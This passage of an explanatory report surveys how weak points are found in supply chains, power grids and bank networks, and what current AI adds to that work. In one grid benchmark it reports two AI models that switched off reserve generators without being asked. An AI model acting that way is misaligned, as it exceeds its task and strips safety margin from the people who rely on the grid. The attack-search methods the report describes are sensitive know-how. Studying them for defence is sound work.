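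*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale* (2026) used large language models to find actual links between firms by reading archived company websites in the semiconductor industry. About 78% of the links it found were missing from a commercial database. The two sources shared 2.3 times as many supplier–customer links as chance would produce, given how many links each firm has. This overlap suggests that the method finds real relationships, but it does not establish how many of the new links are correct. Companies also choose what to put on their websites, and few have a reason to list the maker of a cheap part.

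An incomplete map of a supply network can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Bhattathiripad and Veetil deleted every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending from their US network, because many real datasets effectively omit such links. For the riskiest 0.1% of firms, the estimated average loss from a failure almost doubled, because the deleted links included many alternative suppliers. They conclude that a loss estimated from a partial map is best read as an upper limit.

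This is reasonable when small suppliers are substitutes for large ones, but a small link can also be essential. In the version of their model without substitution, only inputs that make up at least 5% of a firm's spending can stop its production, so a missing part worth a few cents never does. The Hungarian study has a similar limitation because it treats all products from the same industry as interchangeable. If a car maker buys 2% of its electronic components by value from one supplier, losing that supplier removes at most 2% of those components in the model, even if the car maker can't finish any cars without that supplier's parts.

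### The Nexperia dispute

In autumn 2025, car makers ran short of such a part. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost only a few cents. It made many of its silicon wafers in Europe and sent them to a plant in Dongguan, China, which cut them into chips, then packaged and tested the chips. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments came from that plant before the dispute over control of the company (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

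On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Later that month, the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the plant in Dongguan, which was already cut off from foreign customers and was now short of material too.

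At first, car makers kept production going with chips they had in stock. At the end of October, more than three weeks after the export ban, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. Other companies made similar chips, but manufacturers had to test replacements before using them in cars. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

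The Dutch law was meant to keep essential goods available, and there is no sign that the government intended to stop car production. Still, its legal dispute with one company set off a shortage on another continent. The chips' low price probably helped hide the danger, since purchasing departments tend to watch the parts they spend the most on.

Nexperia's Chinese business began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had largely rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global. The Dutch company now treats this recovery as harmful to it. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claims, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's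 $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026). Repairing a supply network after a political dispute can thus split it into two separate networks.

### States that use choke points on purpose

A choke point is a part of a network that many other parts depend on and cannot easily avoid. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* cover story, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the United States has used choke points in finance, information and technology as weapons for more than two decades, and must now protect itself from other countries that can do the same. China's export ban on Nexperia is an example of a country using a choke point this way, although China was responding to the Dutch order.

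States therefore already look for weak points in supply networks and have a way to use them. A government can stop exports from a plant on its territory with a single order. Its officials can find out which products are hard to replace by asking the companies that make them, without using an optimizer. Better network analysis could still show a government which foreign factories would close if the exports stopped, and how soon. Farrell and Newman recommended such analysis for defence in *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (2022), a Nature essay that called for finding and protecting vulnerable parts of the world economy.

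Using a choke point weakens it, because customers who have been cut off once have a strong reason to find another supplier. An export ban is therefore most powerful the first time, and a government that wants to preserve its choke point may prefer to threaten a ban rather than impose one.

### Substitutes and stocks

Stocks only postpone a shortage, but finding another supplier can end it. In Elliott and colleagues' formula, the critical link strength is about 84% when a product has two essential inputs and two possible suppliers for each. Adding a third possible supplier for each input lowers it to about 65%, while adding a third essential input instead raises it to about 90%. The formula assumes that suppliers fail independently. A third supplier adds much less protection if it uses the same chip plant as the first two.

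Bhattathiripad and Veetil's reconstructions suggest that substitution matters more than a country's pattern of supply links. They compared a version in which 99% of links have substitutes with one in which firms cannot replace their main inputs. For the riskiest 0.1% of Japanese firms, the average loss from a single failure was 0.16% of national output in the first version and 48% in the second. Real economies lie between these extremes, and the range is so wide that the result of any search for weak points depends mainly on what it assumes about substitutes. No public statistic records which parts a firm could replace, although its engineers know.

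But substitution takes time. Elliott and colleagues infer from Barrot and Sauvagnat's work that firms need several quarters to change their supply relationships. A firm's survival can depend on how quickly it adjusts. After a fire at a Philips chip plant in 2000, Nokia quickly redesigned components and approved other suppliers. Ericsson, which depended on the same plant, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

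Stocks are most useful for covering this delay. Twenty days of chips are enough for a late ship but not for a six-month export ban, unless a replacement is almost ready. The Government Office for Science reports that manufacturers that rely on imports have held more stock since the COVID-19 pandemic, and it recommends concentrating extra stock on inputs that are critical and hard to replace. Stocks of cheap chips cost little compared with a day's lost car production, so buyers could easily follow this advice for a part like Nexperia's if they knew the part was critical.

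Firms that rush to build stockpiles during a shortage make it worse. If every factory orders twice what it needs for fear of running out, supplies fall even further short of orders. Investors in a fire sale similarly push prices down further by selling to avoid losses. Stockpiles slow the spread of a shortage only if firms build them before it starts.

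## Searching for the worst failure: methods and limits

Firms, banks and grid operators can prepare better if they know which failure to prepare for. Worst-case search is an attempt to find the disturbance of a given size that does the most damage. The size might be the number of power lines that fail or the total fall in asset prices.

If a simulator can calculate the damage from any one disturbance, the obvious method is to try them all. For a network of 10,000 components, at one millisecond per simulation, this would take:

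| Components that fail together | Number of cases | Time to simulate them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | over 5 years |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 13,000 years |

A thousand computers in parallel would finish the triples in two days but would still need 13 years for the sets of four. These times cover only one pattern of supply and demand, so a grid operator would have to start again each time the pattern changed. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that MISO, a US grid operator, checks more than 10,000 single failures every five minutes. At that rate, checking 50 million pairs would take 17 days. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the dangerous cases without simulating all the others.

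### Discarding the harmless cases

The simplest shortcut is to rank cases by a quick estimate of severity and simulate only the top of the list. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) notes that many such rankings are rules of thumb and may drop the most critical cases. Suppose the earlier city, served by a direct line and a detour, needs 240 MW. Losing either route alone is harmless, so a ranking based on single failures would put both routes at the bottom, even though losing them together blacks out the city.

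A safer approach is to discard a case only after proving it harmless. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) uses line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a lost line's flow that moves to each other line, to identify the pairs of outages that might cause an overload. It discards the rest and repeats the calculation on the shorter list. On a model of the Polish grid, two rounds cut roughly 5 million pairs to about 6,000. Of these, 524 did overload a line, and the method guarantees that none of the discarded pairs would. The computation required is comparable to that of an ordinary N-1 check. A later version, *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013), also covers generator failures and certifies 99.9% of all pairs as safe.

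That is a real proof, but a narrow one. It covers pairs, not triples, and only overloads in the simplified DC model.

For larger sets of failures, *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference* proposes using a learned model to shortlist cases for detailed simulation. The method provides an adjustable guarantee on the share of severe cases the shortlist captures, so an operator could decide how much computing time to use for better coverage.

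### Shrinking a damaging set

Losing two randomly chosen lines in a large grid will almost never cause a blackout, but losing 80 usually will. Margaret Eppstein and Paul Hines used this fact to build a search method called Random Chemistry, which Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) describe in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*. The program picks 80 lines at random and checks in a simulator that losing them all causes a large blackout, meaning a loss of at least 5% of demand. It then tries random subsets of 40 until one also causes a large blackout, and repeats this with 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5 lines. If 20 tries at any stage fail, it starts again with a new set. Finally, it tests combinations of the last five lines, starting with pairs, and keeps the first one that still causes a large blackout.

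On the Polish test grid, the search took about 47 simulations to find each pair of failures that causes a large blackout. Picking pairs at random would take almost 8,000, because only 540 of the 4.2 million pairs cause one.

The method also indicates how much it has missed. When the program keeps finding the same pairs, there are probably few left to find. Rezaei and colleagues used the rate of repeats to estimate that there were 540 dangerous pairs, and an exhaustive search confirmed exactly that number. They also found 38,212 of an estimated 64,000 triples that are dangerous only if all three lines fail. These estimates are not proofs, because a combination that the shrinking process rarely isolates could escape both the search and the estimate.

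To measure risk, Rezaei and colleagues weighted each blackout by its probability. Dangerous pairs, and larger sets that contain such a pair, accounted for 99.2% of the risk, because three independent failures at the same time are extremely rare. But an attacker can cause three failures at once, so the tens of thousands of dangerous triples also matter to a defender worried about sabotage.

The risk of a very large blackout can be highest when demand is below its peak, so a search limited to the busiest hours can miss the most dangerous ones. In a test grid with 73 nodes, this risk was greatest at about 70% of the standard load. The cheapest power plants were far from customers, and at moderate demand their output filled the most important lines. At higher demand, more of the power came from nearby plants.

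### An attacker against a defender

Random Chemistry finds blackouts above a chosen size, but not necessarily the largest. To find the largest, researchers model an attacker and a defender. The attacker disables a fixed number of lines, and the defender then adjusts power plants and cuts off customers to keep unserved demand as low as possible. An optimizer searches for the set of lines that leaves the most demand unserved even after the defender's best response. This method needs a full description of the grid, including line limits, generators and demand.

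*A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by narrowing the range within which the worst attack's damage must fall. Each attack the program tries sets a floor, since the worst attack must do at least that much damage. It also sets a ceiling on the damage other attacks could do, on the reasoning that disabling one more line cuts off at most the power that line was carrying. For example, the most damaging attack found so far might cut off 300 MW while the ceiling is 500 MW. After more rounds, the program might find an attack that cuts off 340 MW while the ceiling falls to 343 MW. It then stops because the floor and ceiling are within 1% of each other.

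If the ceiling is valid, this search finds a bad case and proves that no other is much worse. But the ceiling Chio and colleagues use is a rule of thumb that can fail, because operators cannot steer power freely along the remaining lines. An exact version of the method converges more slowly.

On a laptop, the standard version of the search took an average of 93 milliseconds per node to choose eight lines, or about 11 seconds for a grid with 118 nodes. Trying all 30 trillion possible sets of eight lines in that grid would take almost a thousand years at one millisecond each. The test grids ranged from 14 to 4,661 nodes.

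The game exaggerates the danger by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the grid and can disable any lines at the same moment. It also understates the danger by assuming that the defender always finds the best response and, in the standard version, that no further lines trip before operators can act.

### Programs that learn from simulations

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. *Real-Time Risky Fault-Chain Search using Time-Varying Graph RNNs* (2025) applies this to cascading failures. The program observes part of the grid's state, chooses which component fails next, and learns which sequences do the most damage. It uses the layout of the grid to search for new sequences more efficiently. The resulting list of dangerous sequences is not guaranteed to be complete. A program trained this way can easily miss a disaster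 that begins with several harmless steps, because the early scores give no sign of it.

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to stop cascades. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to do this in real time by deliberately disconnecting lines in test grids with 14 and 118 nodes. The program reduced the risk of cascades, and the lines worth disconnecting were usually a small subset that varied with the state of the grid.

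The choice of score strongly affects which failures a search finds. Zhou and colleagues subtract about one point for each new outage, one for each further round of the cascade, and up to one for each deliberate disconnection. A cascade that takes out three lines in a single round therefore scores about −4. If the program disconnects a line and two more then fail in separate rounds, the score is about −5, even though only two lines failed by accident. A search for the worst cascade that used this score would find long cascades more readily than sudden ones.

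Another approach is to replace the simulator with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that learns from cases the simulator has already run. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) trained one on a 118-node grid linked to a communication network. The surrogate cut the time per case from 21.87 to 0.14 milliseconds, a speedup of about 158 times. Simulating all 14.7 million combinations of three components would take about 89 hours, while the surrogate would need about 34 minutes.

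*Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) describes a model that predicts the whole course of a cascade in about 5 milliseconds, 100 to 400 times faster than the simulator it was compared with. But the largest grid tested had 118 nodes, and the model will probably need a different design for grids with thousands of nodes.

A surrogate can be very accurate and still miss dangerous cases because they are so rare. Suppose 5,000 of 50 million pairs are dangerous, and a surrogate classifies 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless pairs correctly. It flags 4,950 dangerous pairs and about 500,000 harmless ones. The false alarms hardly matter, because the simulator can check all the flagged pairs in less than ten minutes at a millisecond each. But the other 50 dangerous pairs go unchecked, because the surrogate has labelled them safe along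 with about 49.5 million harmless ones.

This weakness matters less when choosing a response to a failure that has already happened. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, replayed 2,860 situations in a simulated grid, each with eight different actions, and trained a surrogate on the results. Without intervention, 53.3% of test runs ended in failure. Using the surrogate to choose actions reduced this to 12.2%, almost as low as the 11.1% achieved with the simulator itself.

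*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) works on mathematical proofs about how surrogate models behave over a whole range of inputs. One of its test models predicts whether an outage will start a cascade. The model is small and uses no data about individual lines, which allowed an existing verification tool to handle it. Even a perfect proof would apply only to the surrogate, which may still disagree with the real grid.

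### Networks that defeat every fast method

These methods do well on test grids, but there are networks on which no fast method can succeed. Hemenway and Khanna proved this for a financial model by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson. Banks in the model own outside assets and shares in each other, and a bank whose value falls below a threshold suffers a further, sudden loss. A regulator wants to work out how many banks could fail. The regulator knows every holding, every price and the largest total amount by which asset prices could fall, but not which assets will lose value.

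To see why the worst set of price falls is so hard to find, suppose 200 small banks each own one asset, and 200 holding companies own shares in some of the small banks. A small bank fails if its asset loses 1, and the losses across all assets total 20, so at most 20 small banks can fail directly. A holding company fails only if 20 of the small banks it owns shares in fail.

To bring down many holding companies, the price falls must hit 20 small banks that all have the same owners. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 20 banks out of 200. Finding the largest group with equal numbers of small banks and holding companies, in which every bank is linked to every company, is a well-known NP-hard problem. A fast method for finding the worst shock would also solve that problem.

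Hemenway and Khanna then attach a long chain of banks to each holding company, so that the company's failure brings down the whole chain. With chains of 100 banks, a shock to 20 small banks that share 20 holding companies causes 2,040 failures. If no group of 20 small banks shares more than two holding companies, the worst shock causes only 222. In large networks built this way, a regulator with perfect information may have no practical way to tell the dangerous network from the much safer one.

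The claim that nobody can even approximate the answer depends on an additional unproven assumption, that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes an extremely long time to solve in the worst case. If this is true, no fast method can always estimate the largest number of failures to within a certain factor, which grows with the network. This holds even if the network has no cycles of ownership. The result does not cover how likely the catastrophic shock is, and it may be very unlikely.

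*On the Computational Complexity of Measuring Global Stability of Banking Networks* (Berman, DasGupta and colleagues, 2018) examines the related problem of finding the smallest set of banks whose losses would bring down the entire network. This problem is also hard to approximate, especially if banks differ in size.

Another difficulty with their model is that hitting more banks can do less damage. In an example with five banks, losses at A and B bring both down. Their combined losses then bring down C, whose failure brings down D and E. If all five lose assets at once, C fails before the losses from A and B can reach it, so it passes on only its own small loss, and D and E survive. A method like Random Chemistry, which starts from a large damaging set, could miss the danger from A and B in such a network.

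Simple networks are much easier to analyse. If the lending forms a tree, in which each bank lends to at most one other, and every bank would fail when hit directly, Berman and colleagues can quickly find the exact smallest set of banks that must be hit to bring down the whole network. They can also prove that some of these networks are safe against small attacks. In one case, no bank borrows from more than three others, each has equity worth 10% of its assets, and the shock destroys 15% of a bank's outside assets. An attacker would then have to hit more than 22% of the banks to bring down the whole network. Papp and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Debt Swapping for Risk Mitigation in Financial Networks*, likewise find that identifying the worst shock to a single bank is NP-hard in general but can be solved efficiently for trees.

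### Finding one failure and proving there is none

These hardness results protect against an attacker less than they may seem to, because they concern the worst networks that anyone could construct. The proof by Hemenway and Khanna also relies on thresholds chosen to make the search as hard as possible. Real networks may be much easier to search. Finding the worst set of lines in a power grid is NP-hard too, yet computers have tested every pair of lines in the Polish model.

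The difficulty of finding the worst failure is mostly a problem for the defender, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently bad failure and can confirm it with a single simulation. A defender who wants to be sure that no such failure exists has to rule out every possibility. An attacker using the surrogate that missed 50 dangerous pairs would still have had 4,950 to choose from.

An unsuccessful search is also poor evidence of safety. If 1,000 of 167 billion triples are dangerous, a million random tests have about a 0.6% chance of finding even one. To be confident that a network is safe, a defender needs an upper bound on the possible damage, like the one in the attacker-defender game.

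Calafiore and colleagues have calculated such ceilings for financial contagion, using a version of the clearing model that includes shared holdings. Linear programming, a fast, standard optimization method, can handle this model as long as every bank can cover its debts outside the banking system. When that condition fails, some banks may pay other banks nothing. The researchers therefore give each bank a variable that is 1 if it may pay other banks and 0 if it may not. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no choices with ordinary quantities. They prove that it gives the correct payments for any one shock.

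To find the worst shock, they again compute a lower and an upper bound on the loss it causes. The lower bound is the largest loss among the shocks they try. For the upper bound, they fix in advance which banks may pay and find the worst loss under that pattern. Forbidding a bank to pay can only increase the total of unpaid debts, so this loss is at least as large as the true worst loss. The crudest pattern, in which no bank pays, gives an upper bound of 100%. Better patterns lower the bound, and so does dividing the possible shocks into small regions and choosing a separate pattern for each.

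They tried this on an artificial network of 25 banks, with price falls up to twice the size at which linear programming stops working. The worst of 1,536 shocks left 10.5% of debts between banks unpaid. Using 27 candidate patterns lowered the ceiling on this share from 100% to 16.8%. Dividing the shocks into 61 regions lowered it to 10.5%, the same as the worst result found, which proves that the search had already found the worst shock. The whole calculation took about half a second.

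In the largest network, which had 353 banks, the floor and ceiling also met for price falls of 1.5, 2 and 3 times the critical size. At three times, the worst shock left 8.2% of debts unpaid, and the proof took 21 seconds. At five times, the researchers calculated only a floor, which was 13.8%. They say a tight ceiling would require dividing the shocks much more finely.

This does not contradict Hemenway and Khanna. The artificial network had 353 banks but only five assets, so a shock could come from only a few directions, while the hard networks have a separate asset for each small bank. If prices can move independently and some banks gain when a price falls, one of the calculations has to consider 2^m combinations of price movements for m assets, which is over a million for 20 assets. The model also leaves out the costs of bankruptcy and fire sales. Still, a supervisor worried mainly about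 a few types of asset could reasonably hope for a proof instead of a list of scenarios.

### Errors in the model

All of these methods search a model of the network, and an optimizer finds errors in the model as readily as weak points in the network. Suppose a simulator covers a million cases. One would really cut off 3,000 MW and the rest are harmless, but a programming error makes ten of the harmless cases appear to cut off 5,000 MW. Someone who tested a thousand cases at random would probably miss the error. A search for the largest blackout would put the ten false cases at the top of its list.

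The scoring used by Zhou and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their program loses 100 points if the power-flow equations fail to converge, which the simulation records as a system failure. That penalty is sensible when the aim is to prevent cascades, but a program rewarded for causing damage could earn those 100 points whenever the calculation broke down, whether or not the real grid would have failed.

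A model can also miss real weaknesses because of what it leaves out. Chio and colleagues measured this by adding a step in which overloaded lines trip before operators can respond. The worst attack then did 60.8% more damage on average under normal conditions, and 135.6% more under heavy load. Only about half of the lines targeted in the standard model remained targets, and in 22% of the cases under normal conditions the two models had no target in common. On a 240-node test grid, replacing one of the three targeted lines raised the loss from 14.5% to 25.1% of demand.

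They then tried a more detailed simulator that tracks how generators behave from moment to moment. The worst loss of two lines did 13% more damage than in their simpler model, but the search took almost two hours instead of four minutes. The detailed simulator could not handle a grid that splits into separate islands, so the researchers excluded every attack that would do this. The search may therefore have missed some of the most damaging cases.

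Even a correct model needs accurate data. Hemenway and Khanna show that errors in the data can grow as they pass through cycles of ownership. If outside investors hold only 5% of each bank, a small change in one shareholding can shift market values by at least about 10 times as much in the worst networks. A regulator would have to know every holding very precisely to trust the result of a search.

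Grid operators can rule out false alarms by checking the worst cases with a more detailed simulator and against the settings of the actual equipment. Missed cases are harder to catch because they aren't on the list to be checked. For example, the simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used relies on the DC model, so searching with it would not have found the cascade of rising voltages that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

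## What current AI adds, and what separates finding from triggering

Programs that search for the worst failure do not need a chatbot or an AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction). But people still have to build the model of the network, decide what counts as damage and judge whether the answer makes sense. Konjicija and Peleš (2026) argue in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* that computers now run power-flow calculations so quickly that human decisions have become the main bottleneck. Language models that can read documents, write code and operate other software could take over part of the work people do now.

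### Building a model from scattered documents

AI's clearest contribution so far is reading large amounts of text. For the map of the semiconductor industry described earlier, the researchers started with more than 21,000 firms and 170 million archived web pages, more than any team could read. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and ended up with about 1,300 linked firms. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* reports that, in a check against pages labelled by people, 88% of the pages the model flagged did describe a business relationship, and the model caught 70% of the pages that described one. The researchers had tuned the method to avoid false links, even if that meant missing real ones. This is sensible for studying an industry's overall structure, but less so for finding a hidden dependency,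 which may be on a page the model missed.

Newer systems search beyond a fixed collection of pages. *Helicase* (2026) describes AI agents that look for gaps in a supply map and search for information to fill them, including which ingredients a product depends on.

Power grids are harder to map this way because the important data are confidential. In the United States, federal rules restrict access to detailed grid models, and researchers who get access may not share them. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (Britto, Spina and colleagues, 2026) models the grid in 48 US states using only public sources, such as a map made by volunteers, government statistics on power plants and the census. The largest model has 21,697 nodes. For 42 of the 48 states, a solver found workable generator outputs for the busiest hour under the strictest setting for how far limits could be loosened.

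These models behave like real grids but are not copies of them, and Britto and colleagues say they did not aim to copy the true grid. The electrical properties of the lines come from textbook tables, and the demand at each node is estimated from population. Between 15% and 30% of US lines on the volunteer map have no recorded voltage. The map also shows several parallel circuits as one line.

The last gap alone could ruin a search for weak points. In the earlier example, a city that needs 300 MW loses power if its direct line fails, because the detour cannot carry the full load. Suppose the direct route has two parallel circuits but the map shows only one. A search of the map would wrongly report that a single failure could black out the city. If one circuit failed, the other would carry 200 MW, the detour would carry the rest, and the city would keep its power. The pipeline is mostly conventional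 data processing, so this kind of work doesn't require a language model. A model could speed up building a similar pipeline for another country, but it cannot look up unpublished line ratings.

### Tests of AI agents on power grids

Several groups have connected language models to grid simulators. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) presents an agent that takes a plain-language request to connect something new to the grid, then chooses and runs the simulations needed to assess it, including an N-1 check and a test of stability just after a fault. This makes specialist software easier to use, but it doesn't show how well agents find dangerous failures.

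Konjicija and Peleš asked four models to find the most critical single-line outages in an invented grid with 200 nodes. The models took between two and five minutes. All four identified the outage that would raise costs the most, by 21.6%. Two other outages were more serious because no generator settings would keep the grid within its limits after either one, which could mean a blackout. Three models found only one of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither. Konjicija and Peleš think the models did not look far enough down a list of heavily loaded lines, and that they prioritized cost because the instructions mentioned it first. A broader search would have found the missing outage.

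In a trick task from the same study, the researchers asked the models to cut a grid's costs by adjusting generator output that was already set as cheaply as possible. Two models correctly reported no improvement. The other two cut costs by more than a third by switching generators off, which the researchers had not asked for. This saved money because the grid was running many generators in reserve. On a real grid, an agent that made this mistake unsupervised could remove the spare capacity that protects against a cascade.

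The most relevant test is by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*. They used a standard test grid with 39 nodes and 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of outages. Each agent could simulate only 80 pairs and then had to submit a list of the 20 worst. These are the average results over eight versions of the grid:

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Worst pair found, compared with the true worst |
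|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% | 93% as severe |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% as severe |
| Pairs of the most heavily loaded lines | 52% | Found it every time |

GPT-5.5 did much better than chance at finding the 20 worst pairs, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. But it did worse than a simple rule of thumb that was among the tools it could have used. The three other language models submitted lists that contained 8% or less of the worst pairs. One of them had found 13% in its simulations but usually failed to submit a list. None of the four used the tool the test provided for making the grid safer.

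The limit of 80 simulations is artificial. At a millisecond each, a computer could check all 1,035 pairs in about a second, and an agent free to write its own program could do that. The test therefore measures how well a model chooses which combinations to simulate. This skill matters for triples and larger sets on a real grid, but not for pairs on a small one.

Agents are already close to perfect on short, well-defined problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) sets 41 types of engineering task, such as calculating a fault current or choosing a relay setting. Two of the three agents in the main test gave workable answers to all 41 newly generated problems. In one case, all three agents named the same faulty section of a network, and the marking program wrongly rejected the answer. A worst-case search tends to turn up errors in its own model, so an agent that can spot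 them would be useful. But the tasks involve only a few nodes and do not require professional simulators.

AI models seem to perform worse when an answer depends on many parts at once, as it does in a cascade. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled with analysis across several, often even after retrieving the information they needed. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which concerns the French grid operator RTE, notes that real grid studies also involve large networks, confidential data, many different tools and strict procedures, while most demonstrations use simplified cases.

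These results probably understate what agents can do now, because they all come from AI models available by mid-2026, and OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-5.5. There seems to be no comparable public test of agents on models of financial contagion.

### Improving the search programs

A language model is a slow way to check one failure after another. In Konjicija and Peleš's system, each decision by the model took 20 to 30 seconds, while a basic power-flow simulation took about 0.02 seconds. A conventional program could run a thousand simulations in the time the model took to make one decision. It therefore makes more sense to have the model write or improve the search program.

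*NetBreaker* (2026) compares methods for breaking up networks. In one of them, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program for ranking nodes and keeps the versions that work best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms by similar trial and selection, has worked on the related problem of setting a grid's generators to minimize cost while respecting all limits, including those on voltage. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the share of cases in which the company's learned model found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. The aim was to run grids better, but a faster solver also speeds up any search that calls it millions of times.

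The same is true of learned solvers in general. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes one, GENCO, that is orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers for the full alternating-current equations. It also calculates quantities that the DC model leaves out, so it could extend large searches to voltage problems. Finding a cascade like the Iberian one would still require the relay settings.

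Some of what a model learns on one grid can also apply to another. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* combines a language model with a model of the grid's layout to predict, from the first four steps of a simulated cascade, whether its final size will be small, medium, large or very large. The combined model scored 0.94 and 0.92 out of 1 on the two test grids it was trained for. When trained on the smaller grid and applied to the larger, it was right 72% of the time, or 83% after a little extra data from the new grid. An outsider could therefore train such a model on public test cases, but would need the power flow on every line to use it on a real grid.

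### Weaknesses AI has found in software and ciphers

AI has found hidden weaknesses in real computer systems. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of working out how to exploit it.

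The gain in exploiting flaws was large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws is less certain. In 21 well-known organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

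The result that most resembles finding a hidden fragility came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a method for proving that a digital message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it to protect real data. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly helped with organization. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack needs about 67 million times less computation than experts had expected, but the larger versions remain impractical to break. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)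 confirms that the finding affected a design by its own staff and their colleagues.

Several copies of the model worked on HAWK in parallel. One dismissed the central idea as unworkable, but another pursued it and found that it worked. A human team can recover from the same mistake, but few teams can spare many researchers to follow up ideas that a colleague has already rejected.

### How far the comparison with networks holds

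The text of a program or cipher contains everything that determines how it behaves, so anyone with a copy can attack it in private as often as they like and see at once whether the attack works. Anthropic was confident in the HAWK result because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer. In about a week, Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Because that attack would take far too many resources to carry out, two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct, even though every detail of the cipher is public.

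Weak points in a power grid are much harder for an outsider to find than flaws in software. Some of the information needed is secret, the rest changes from hour to hour, and nobody can black out a region to test a prediction. A trading firm can learn something about a market by placing small orders, but not how many buyers will remain during a crash. A dangerous combination of power lines also exists in only one grid and may become harmless within hours, whereas a flaw in a popular program exists in every copy until someone fixes it.

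A grid operator already has much of this information, so it is more like a company that lets AI examine its own code. If AI becomes good at finding cascades, the operator can benefit before most attackers can.

It's less clear whether AI can find kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for, like the cascade of rising voltages in Spain. A conventional search program can only find failures that its model includes. The HAWK attack suggests AI might do better, because experts had looked for years without finding it. But Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

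No published study appears to show AI finding a previously unknown cascade point in a real network. The experiments with AI agents described here used standard test cases or invented grids. The nearest result from a real grid comes from Yang and colleagues, who used conventional simulation and confidential data to identify vulnerable lines in North America. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that AI cannot do it, because an operator or government that found such a point would have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack because nobody depended on HAWK.

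### From a weak point to a collapse

Even if AI found a hidden weak point, such as the 330 MW limit in the four-line example, anyone trying to exploit it would still need current data, a way to disconnect a line and the right timing. The attempt would also have to get past the grid's automatic protection and succeed before operators respond.

AI only partly weakens the first of these barriers. It can assemble public documents into a rough model, as the supply-chain studies show, but those documents don't include live power flows or relay settings. The gap is smaller in markets because prices are public, although the positions and debts that cause fire sales are mostly private.

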